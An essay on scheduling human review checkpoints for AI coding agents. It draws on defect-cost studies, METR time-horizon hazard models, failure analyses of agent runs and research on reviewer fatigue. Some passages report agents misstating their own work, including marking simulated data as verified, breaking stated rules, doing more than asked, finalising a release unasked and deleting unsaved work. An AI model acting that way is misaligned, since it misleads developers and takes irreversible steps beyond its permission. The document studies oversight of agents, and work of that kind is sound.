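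After release, a fix also has to reach systems already in use, which adds to its cost. A 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel, cited by Menzies and colleagues, describes an exponential increase in the cost of patching software in the field compared with fixing it during system test. Jones points out that updating a device without a suitable connection may mean returning it to the manufacturer or sending an engineer to the customer. Even ordinary business software can be hard to update while people depend on it. LexBlog's *IBM betting 5B it can fix bugs that Anthropic AI has found* (2026) relays a report that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to patching open-source software for companies whose critical systems can't risk the disruption of an update. This commitment suggests that getting fixes safely into running systems remains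 a large job even when AI finds flaws faster, though it doesn't measure the cost per fix.

### Why a flat curve does not make review optional

None of the projects behind the Menzies result waited until everything was finished before reviewing the work, so the result doesn't support letting an agent run that long without review. Their teams fixed 44% of errors before coding began. The errors that reached system test had slipped past several reviews, and nobody knows how much work the others would have taken to fix if they had been left in place. A misunderstood requirement that affects every module is probably easier to notice in a design inspection than an odd rounding rule. If so, the reviews removed many of the errors that would have taken a lot of work to fix later, which is partly why the late fixes in the data took so little.

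The 10 minutes for a coding error in code review include the review itself, so review doesn't add time on top of that figure. Suppose a team makes 100 coding errors. If code reviews remove 60 of them at 10 minutes each and system test removes the other 40 at 13 minutes each, the total is 1,120 minutes. If the team skips the reviews and system test removes all 100, the total is 1,300 minutes. These totals are rough because they treat medians as averages. The figures also exclude sessions that found no errors, which makes both reviews and tests look faster than they are. The second total also assumes, improbably, that testers would find every error and that 100 errors at once would be no harder to untangle than 40.

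Boehm and Basili report figures from NASA showing that only 5% of fixes took more than an hour with Cleanroom, a disciplined process that puts great effort into preventing defects, compared with more than 60% with the standard process. The teams may have differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a flat curve depends partly on how a team works.

The study's implications for agents depend on the type of error. An agent that runs the tests after each edit is in much the same position as the teams in the study for errors like the amounts in cents, and a person gains little by looking earlier. But if the agent misreads the request, a long run creates the conditions that the 171 projects avoided, in which dependent work accumulates and nobody who could recognise the mistake is looking.

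Early review also has drawbacks, which supporters of the steep curve tend to leave out. Jones notes that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try running software, and that some coding mistakes only show up once the parts work together. That is another reason to show finance a sample file. Reviewers will spend time and find little if a checkpoint comes before there is anything useful to look at.

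### The parts of a late fix

Much of the disagreement about how much harder errors are to fix late comes from combining different kinds of work. A late fix can involve finding the error, diagnosing its cause, changing the faulty part, redoing the work that depends on it, and dealing with harm already done. The effort these tasks take grows at different rates the longer the error remains, and using an agent reduces that effort much more for some tasks than for others.

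Errors take less work to find when the code contradicts something a machine can check, such as a test or a known security rule. An agent can write more tests and run them overnight, or search the whole project for a pattern that has already caused a failure. It can't find the misread request this way, because that mistake surfaces only when a bookkeeper tries to use the file. Speeding up the agent doesn't change this, so finding the mistake sooner requires an earlier checkpoint with the bookkeeper.

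Diagnosing an error takes little time in a review, because the reviewer is looking at the mistake itself. Nichols and colleagues explain that in a test, developers see only a symptom and must isolate the defect that causes it. After months of changes, the cause may be far from the symptom. Agents should help a great deal with this search, since they can read the logs, rerun old versions and narrow down which commit introduced the fault. But for the billing error, most of the diagnosis consists of asking what finance meant, and the person who wrote the request may no longer remember.

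Agents save the most time on changing the faulty part. Menzies and colleagues quote the software author Steve McConnell for the textbook explanation of the steep curve, which is that one altered sentence in a specification can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. An agent can make edits on that scale in minutes. Menzies and colleagues suggest that better tools have already flattened the curve. If so, agents probably flatten it further for this part of the work, although none of these studies measured that.

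The agent can quickly rewrite the dependent email, import and documentation, but a person must review all three again. Repeating tests on real equipment takes as long as it did the first time. If another team has already built on the exported file, its members have to change their own work and agree on a date for switching to the corrected file.

Agents do little to reduce the cost of harm already done. An agent may help list the wrong entries in the accounts, but somebody still has to decide how to correct them, tell the people affected and perhaps refund a customer. Boehm and Basili use a commercial billing system as their example of software in which the operational cost of defects roughly equals the cost of development and maintenance. That operational cost includes lost working time, lost sales and litigation. In the worst cases, no repair is possible. McConnell (2001) recalls two American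 space missions that failed in 1999 because of software errors, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The table uses invented but plausible numbers for the billing export to show how these parts combine. It counts only people's time, in minutes. The early error is found when finance opens the first sample file, and the late one is found after the month's accounts are closed and the email, import and documentation exist.

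| Part of the fix | Early, by hand | Early, with an agent | Late, by hand | Late, with an agent |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Finding | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Diagnosing | 5 | 2 | 60 | 15 |
| Changing | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Redoing dependent work | 0 | 0 | 480 | 90 |
| Harm already done | 0 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 830 | 368 |

A late fix takes less than half as much of people's time with an agent as it does by hand. The time a checkpoint can save, which is the difference between a late fix and an early one, falls from 790 minutes to 358. A calculation of the review interval should use this difference rather than the ratio of late to early fix time. The ratio rises from about 21 to about 37 because agents shorten early fixes by a larger proportion than late ones, so a reader who saw only the ratio would wrongly conclude that agents had made delay worse.

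Harm also accounts for more of the extra cost when an agent does the work (67%) than when people do it by hand (30%). As agents get better at rewriting code, the age of an error should matter less, and whether anyone has acted on it should matter more. In the billing project, the checkpoint most worth keeping is therefore the one before the accounting import first writes to the real accounts, even if the developer lets the agent build everything before then without stopping.

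## How errors arise and spread in a long agent run

The value of a checkpoint also depends on how likely the agent is to have made a serious mistake by then. Suppose the billing export, the monthly email and the accounting import together amount to ten human-hours of work. An agent that averages one serious mistake per hundred human-hours will usually finish all three without one, while an agent that averages one per ten will probably make at least one.

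### The length of task an agent can complete

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. Its staff write software tasks that a program can score, then pay skilled engineers to attempt them and time the attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

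*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 human-hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold in a year, whereas METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A review interval calculated from today's horizon will be out of date within months.

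The hours in a 27-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The engineers METR hires are also new to each task, so their times are like those of a freelancer on the first day. A developer who knows the billing system might need four hours for a job that would take a newcomer eight, and eight hours is the figure to compare with the horizon.

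The 27-hour figure is uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set, the human time is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid timed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

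METR's tasks also leave out misunderstandings of what the user wants, which matter a great deal for review. The tasks are self-contained, and their instructions define success. If the billing export had been a METR task, the instructions would have specified that finance wanted one row per item. The horizon therefore measures how often an agent fails at a clear request. METR has begun to test vaguer work, with weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR's employees found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

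### A constant chance of failure

A time horizon gives the chance of success at only one length of task, and few people would choose a review interval at which the work fails half the time. To get from the horizon to shorter stretches of work, we need a rule for how success declines with length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far into the task it is. The chance of completing a task of t human-hours is then

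S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, and h plays the part of the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because it has to succeed twice. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

With a horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives a success rate of about 97% on a task of one human-hour and 81% on a task of eight. The hazard rate is 1 − 2^(−1/27), or 2.5% per human-hour. The formula gives a 90% success rate on tasks about a seventh as long as the horizon (four hours here) and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long (23 minutes).

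Ord checked the rule against METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The formula predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the measurements were. The rule fitted people's results less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, although mixing strong and weak engineers in one group could produce the same pattern.

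If the hazard were constant, the twentieth hour of a run would be as risky as the first. The agent's reliability would then be no reason to schedule the first review early, and a developer could space reviews evenly.

### A chance of failure that declines

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, described a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. In terms of the time horizon, it is

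S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also notes that newer models have a lower hazard at every point in a task, but k has hardly changed over the years, so the hazard declines in much the same way.

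The table applies both formulas to a horizon of 27 hours. Hamilton fitted k to earlier models and mostly shorter tasks, so the right-hand column is valid only if k is still 0.6.

| Length of task in human-hours | Chance of success, constant hazard | Chance of success, declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
| --: | --: | --: |
| 0.25 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | 81% | 72% |
| 27 | 50% | 50% |
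| 54 | 25% | 35% |
| 80 | 13% | 26% |

For the same horizon, a declining hazard makes short tasks riskier and very long ones safer than a constant hazard does. The chance of failure in the first human-hour is 9% instead of 2.5%. For an agent that has not yet failed, the chance falls to about 5% in the second hour, 2.5% in the eighth and 1.5% in the twenty-seventh.

A declining hazard favours an early first checkpoint and longer gaps after it. A developer who accepts a 10% chance of a fatal error between reviews would review every 4.1 human-hours if the hazard were constant. With the declining hazard, they would review at 1.2, 3.7, 7.3 and 11.8 human-hours. The lengthening gaps make sense only if the later work continues the same task. If the agent finishes the export and starts on an import into software it has not yet touched, the hazard may return to its initial level, and the next review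 should again come after about an hour's work.

The reason the hazard declines is unclear. Perhaps an agent that has got through the early part of a task has understood it and has working tests to rely on. But the decline could also come from mixing tasks that suit the agent with tasks that don't. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and the agent has a 20% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 1% chance in each hour of an easy one. The average hazard in the first hour is 10.5%. After eight hours, 17% of the hard runs have not failed, compared with 92% of the easy ones, so the average hazard in the ninth hour is only about 4%. The average has fallen by more than half, although the agent's hazard on each kind of task has stayed the same.

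METR's results suggest that this sorting explains at least part of the decline. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if sorting is the cause, an early checkpoint is useful because it can reveal which kind of task the agent is working on.

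None of these curves is a safe guide for tasks where even one failure in a hundred is too many, which may include an import that writes to the company's accounts. With a 27-hour horizon, the constant hazard gives 99% reliability on tasks of up to 23 minutes, while the declining hazard gives it only up to about a minute and a half. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that it makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

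Splitting the work into ever smaller pieces may not help much either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. If that holds for ordinary programming, cutting a half-hour task into two-minute steps would give the developer many more reviews, while each step would be hardly any easier for the agent than the whole task.

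### When the error happens inside a run

All of these curves compare tasks of different lengths, and nobody recorded when the agents failed. METR's scoring program examines the finished work, so a failed eight-hour task might have gone wrong in the first ten minutes or the last. The previous calculation's 2.5% for the eighth hour comes from comparing success on eight-hour and seven-hour tasks, and longer tasks may also differ in kind. Runs in which most errors happen late could produce the same curve. Finding out when agents go wrong requires reading what they did during the run.

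In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,794 agent runs, 1,184 of which had failed. The runs combined seven models with three harnesses on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. A language model drafted notes on each run, then two people read the whole run and decided every label. In each failed run, they marked the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

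| Event in a failed run | Median step |
| :-- | --: |
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Last chance of recovery passes | 12 |
| First visible sign | 16 |
| Run ends | 27 |

One of the runs shows how an error can stay hidden for many steps. The agent had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2 it tried to move into the project's folder, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built every page in the wrong place. The error surfaced only at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site and the version-control program found no project there.

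These results support an early first checkpoint more directly than the curves do, but they don't support placing it at any particular step. The models date from 2025, and the various combinations passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks. Current models probably avoid many of those early errors, and their runs can be far longer. The error's position within the run also depends partly on what the agent does afterwards. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after recovery had become hopeless. The others continued, and the longer a run continues after an error, the earlier in the run the error seems to fall.

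A person could rarely have intervened in time to prevent the damage. In half of the failed runs, the agent had at most one step to recover after the decisive error, although in a fifth it had more than ten. A checkpoint can still limit how much the agent builds on the mistake. "Never recovered" means only that the agent did not fix the error by itself. A developer who looked at step 12 could have moved the website to the right folder in a minute.

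In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed and ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 31%, was an assumption about the task or the system that the agent never checked. Another 24% came from a lack of knowledge about a tool or subject, and 15% from neglecting a stated requirement. The billing agent's assumption that finance wanted one row per invoice was also unchecked, but the agent could not have corrected it by reading the project's files.

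Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could spot these failures as they happened. This monitor read a run up to a certain step and judged whether it was already beyond recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of these runs when given just the task's name. Giving it the requirements raised this to 29%. Detection of neglected requirements improved most, from 3% to 22%. Human reviewers may well do better, but they too need to know what the work is supposed to achieve.

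### How one error contaminates later steps

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, usually within five steps. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents reacted to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. In a quarter of the failed runs, the agent mostly tried to fix something that was not the cause, and these attempts made up 39% of all the steps taken after recovery had become impossible.

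An error spreads because the model starts each turn from the text and files that earlier turns produced. By the time the billing agent builds the email and the import, the plan, the function and the passing tests are all based on one row per invoice. The agent's original guess now looks like an established fact, so it has no reason to go back to the request.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs, recording where each error began, which later steps reused it, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded to any contradiction. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 74 of the runs, the agents kept the faulty information and used it again, which the paper calls contamination. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. Invented facts reached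 the final output after a median of five steps, and misread observations after a median of 8.5.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and went on as before. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms remarked that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

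In 34 runs, agents noticed a problem and responded, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but they never completely removed the faulty information. When they changed the plan, they took a different next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have followed it again. So after going back to an older commit in the billing project, the developer also has to correct the plan and any notes that mention one row per invoice, or start a new session with a better request.

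In one of the study's examples, a single odd decision used up the rest of the run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that no reply had come. A person who glanced at the chat after five minutes would have seen the problem, whereas a turn limit would only have ended the waiting.

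These numbers are weaker evidence about coding agents than they appear. Nearly all the runs came from teams of agents that answered research questions, and almost none changed anything outside the team's own workspace. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and nobody has yet systematically checked its annotations against human judgement. In cases where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude chose the same step or a neighbouring one 59% of the time. When they disagreed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. In programming, errors may be caught more often, because tests and compilers detect many that would go unnoticed in research, but they may also last longer, because code stays in the project after the conversation ends.

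Finding one error at a checkpoint also doesn't show that the rest of the work is sound. Wang and colleagues found a second, unrelated error that contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs.

### What goes wrong in developers' own projects

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, have fixed instructions and no developer who can object. The researchers defined misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or complains. A language model searched the logs for such episodes, and a second pass discarded claims that the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes, about 0.8 per session. Human experts checked a sample and judged 93% of it to be genuine.

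| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
| :-- | --: |
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could belong to several categories. Faulty code ranks fourth, and the two most common problems depend on what the developer had said or meant. In 44% of the misreadings, the request left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. The billing agent made the same kind of mistake. METR's clearly specified tasks are designed to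 exclude such gaps, so a hazard rate calculated from a time horizon is likely to be too low for everyday requests.

The study counted only episodes in which the developer noticed the problem. It therefore omits mistakes that an agent corrected before anyone complained and mistakes that nobody had found by the end of the conversation. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, since people complain about a failure more readily than they confirm a repair. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of cases, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The main exception was incorrect commands, a fifth of which agents corrected by themselves, presumably because the error message appeared at once.

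Most of the episodes did little harm. In 90.5% the developer lost only time, effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did easily reversible damage to the project or another system. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalised a release without asking, and in another, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted unsaved work. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the damage ratings came from a model whose ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample.

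These mild consequences occurred under close supervision. Developers typically wrote three to five messages per session, so they could object before the agent had built much on a mistake. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as people delegate longer jobs, and their comparison of code editors with the command line gives some support to that view. Agents in editors caused one episode for about every eight messages from the developer, and agents on the command line caused one for about every twenty, but command-line users tend to hand over more work with each message. Of the damage that command-line agents caused, 8% affected outside systems, compared with 2% in editors. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not be the cause of these differences.

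Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. The share involving faulty code or a wrong diagnosis also fell, while the share involving broken rules or inaccurate reports grew. If this continues, automated tests will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, and a larger share will need a reviewer who knows what the developer asked for and checks the agent's report against the work.

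Problems also carried over from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the project's next session had a 52% chance of having one too, compared with 34% after a session with none. Difficult projects and vague requests would produce some of this difference even if errors didn't spread, but the same kinds of problem tended to come back. Where two successive sessions both had trouble, incorrect commands followed incorrect commands about four times as often as their overall frequency would predict, and faulty code followed faulty code 1.6 times as often. A wrong path in the project's setup will cause errors in every new session until somebody corrects it. At a checkpoint, the developer should therefore correct the standing instructions or the configuration as well as the code, and then check that the agent follows them, because agents often break rules they have already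 received.

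## What human review costs and what it catches

Tests miss many of the errors that developers complain about, so the value of a checkpoint depends on how many of those errors a reviewer finds and how long the review takes.

### The share of defects that reviewers find

The oldest figures concern inspections, which are formal reviews in which several people study a design or a piece of code and then go through it together in assigned roles. Michael Fagan of IBM proposed the method in *Design and Code Inspections* (1976), when finding and removing errors after coding often accounted for half of a project's development cost. Yoakum's blog post *Inspect Code* (2019) repeats the figure programmers usually cite for Fagan's method, that inspection can account for up to 82% of all errors found. The post also says that inspection takes about 15% of development resources and saves a net 25% to 30%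 of total cost.

The 82% is a share of the errors that somebody found, so inspections catch a smaller share of all the errors that exist. It is also at the high end of published estimates. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* gives 31% to 93% for peer reviews across numerous studies, with a median of around 60%. *Seven Truths About Peer Reviews* puts inspections at 50% to 70%, and a single stage of testing at no more than about 35%. If a review removes 60% of the defects and a test stage then removes 35% of the rest, 26% of the original defects remain.

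Boehm and Basili attribute part of the wide range to the number and type of reviews, the size and complexity of the system, and the share of defects that show up only when the code runs. Reviewers who read from assigned perspectives found 15% to 50% more defects than reviewers without such direction. This is a reason to have one person review the billing export from the perspective of the bookkeeper who will use the file.

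Most teams today use a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read a pull request when they have time. The 60% is probably optimistic for that kind of review. A newer figure of 50%, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), results from how the test was built. It used roughly equal numbers of bugs that people had caught before merging and bugs that people found afterwards.

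### Large changes and fast reading

The best-known advice on the size of a review comes from a 2006 study by Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sells review software. The study covered about 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded about 200 lines, and usually fewer than average when they read faster than about 450 lines an hour. Cohen recommended reading at most 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

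Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so defects found per line are a poor measure of the share that reviewers caught. Large changes may also include more copied or routine code, which has fewer defects to find. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk ran a better test, using records from a training course where programmers reviewed their own work and later testing revealed what they had missed. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

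AI reviewers also miss more bugs in larger changes. Yang and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines cut the odds of detecting a bug by 41%. A reviewer that catches 72% of bugs in a typical change would catch about 60% in a change that much larger. Detection also fell when a change mixed source code, tests and configuration files.

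Most changes at large companies are far below Cohen's limit. Researchers at Google reported in 2018 that the median change there was 24 lines and the median review took less than four hours. An agent can easily make larger changes. If it changes 2,000 lines in an afternoon, reading them carefully at 200 lines an hour takes ten hours, so the reviewer will either spend more than a working day on them or skim.

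### What people miss in an agent's record

A reviewer can also read the agent's trace, which records its plan, actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. The tasks were mostly everyday research, so the results apply to coding only by analogy.

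In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, interrupt and correct the agent. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve price comparisons for an aquarium were wrong. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent had not used the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a run after missing a point in it.

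The second study compared three condensed versions of a trace, which the researchers prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
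| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows sensible steps but not how the agent carried them out. The billing agent's steps would also look sensible.

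For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary trace. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace.

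The detailed results are less encouraging than these averages. They imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with both the old and new interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to this.

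Asking a coding agent to list its assumptions is still worthwhile, because someone from finance could object to an assumption such as "one row per invoice". But the list helps only if the reader knows what the answer should be, and the study's participants were checking questions that other people had written.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers active in a given month opened an average of 21 pull requests in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

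The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company's review process also changed a great deal.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
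| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for detailed review and to have approved the extra pull requests without it.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. This could mean that the lost reviews had caught few problems that would have led to a revert, or that the AI reviewers caught them instead. Reverts also miss mistakes that are repaired with a follow-up change, which is probably how the team would respond if finance got one row per invoice. He and colleagues checked for such repairs and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. Yet bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold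 with heavy AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the data don't show whether the bugs were old or new. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage.

Review also became slower where it still happened. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than 73 hours in 2026. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically, which shortened the overall average but not the wait for pull requests that people commented on.

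Human review is thinning in public projects too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open repositories from 224 organisations that develop or use AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors already worked with less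 review than others before agents arrived.

Agent code may take people more effort to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase in rounds, though reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests.

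### Approval fatigue

A reviewer's attention can also decline with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025, 11,429 reviews in total. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell by half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in a reviewer's earliest reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

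Agents may have written better code as the year went on, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't exclude this. But they found that approval was more closely tied to a reviewer's experience than to the date, and that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. They read the drop in comments as a sign of weaker inspection. That is plausible, but a request for changes needs an explanation and an approval doesn't, so comments would fall somewhat as approvals rose even if people read just as carefully. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog.

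In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests. These self-reports don't show whether reviewers stay cautious, since people who start out sceptical can still relax after many harmless changes.

The problem is worse for prompts to approve single actions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user approval contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar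 prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a session and one request is dangerous. Reading each for ten seconds takes 33 minutes. Someone who approves everything without reading saves that half hour and is right 99.5% of the time, so they learn to see reading as pointless. If the agent asked only ten times, the same 33 minutes would allow more than three minutes per request. If the dangerous request were still among them, it would be one in ten instead of one in 200. A second AI model can reduce the number of requests by approving routine actions, as it does in the automatic modes of Claude Code and Codex. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues on similar grounds that people should review consequential, hard-to-reverse changes before they are made, but it offers no measurements of habituation.

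These studies show that people approve more and read less as requests accumulate, but not how quickly their detection of dangerous requests falls. Measuring that would take an experiment that hides dangerous requests among growing numbers of harmless ones and counts how many of the dangerous ones reviewers approve.

### The fixed and the proportional cost of a review

Part of the time a review takes doesn't depend on the size of the change. The reviewer has to stop other work, open the project, remember what the agent was supposed to do, and later find the way back to the interrupted task. The rest grows with the amount there is to read. In minutes of the reviewer's time,

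review time = F + v × L

where F is the fixed part, L is the number of changed lines and v is the reading time per line. The table assumes a job of 400 changed lines, a fixed part of 15 minutes, and a reading speed of 300 lines an hour, which makes v 0.2 minutes. The 15 minutes are a guess, and each team should replace them with its own figure.

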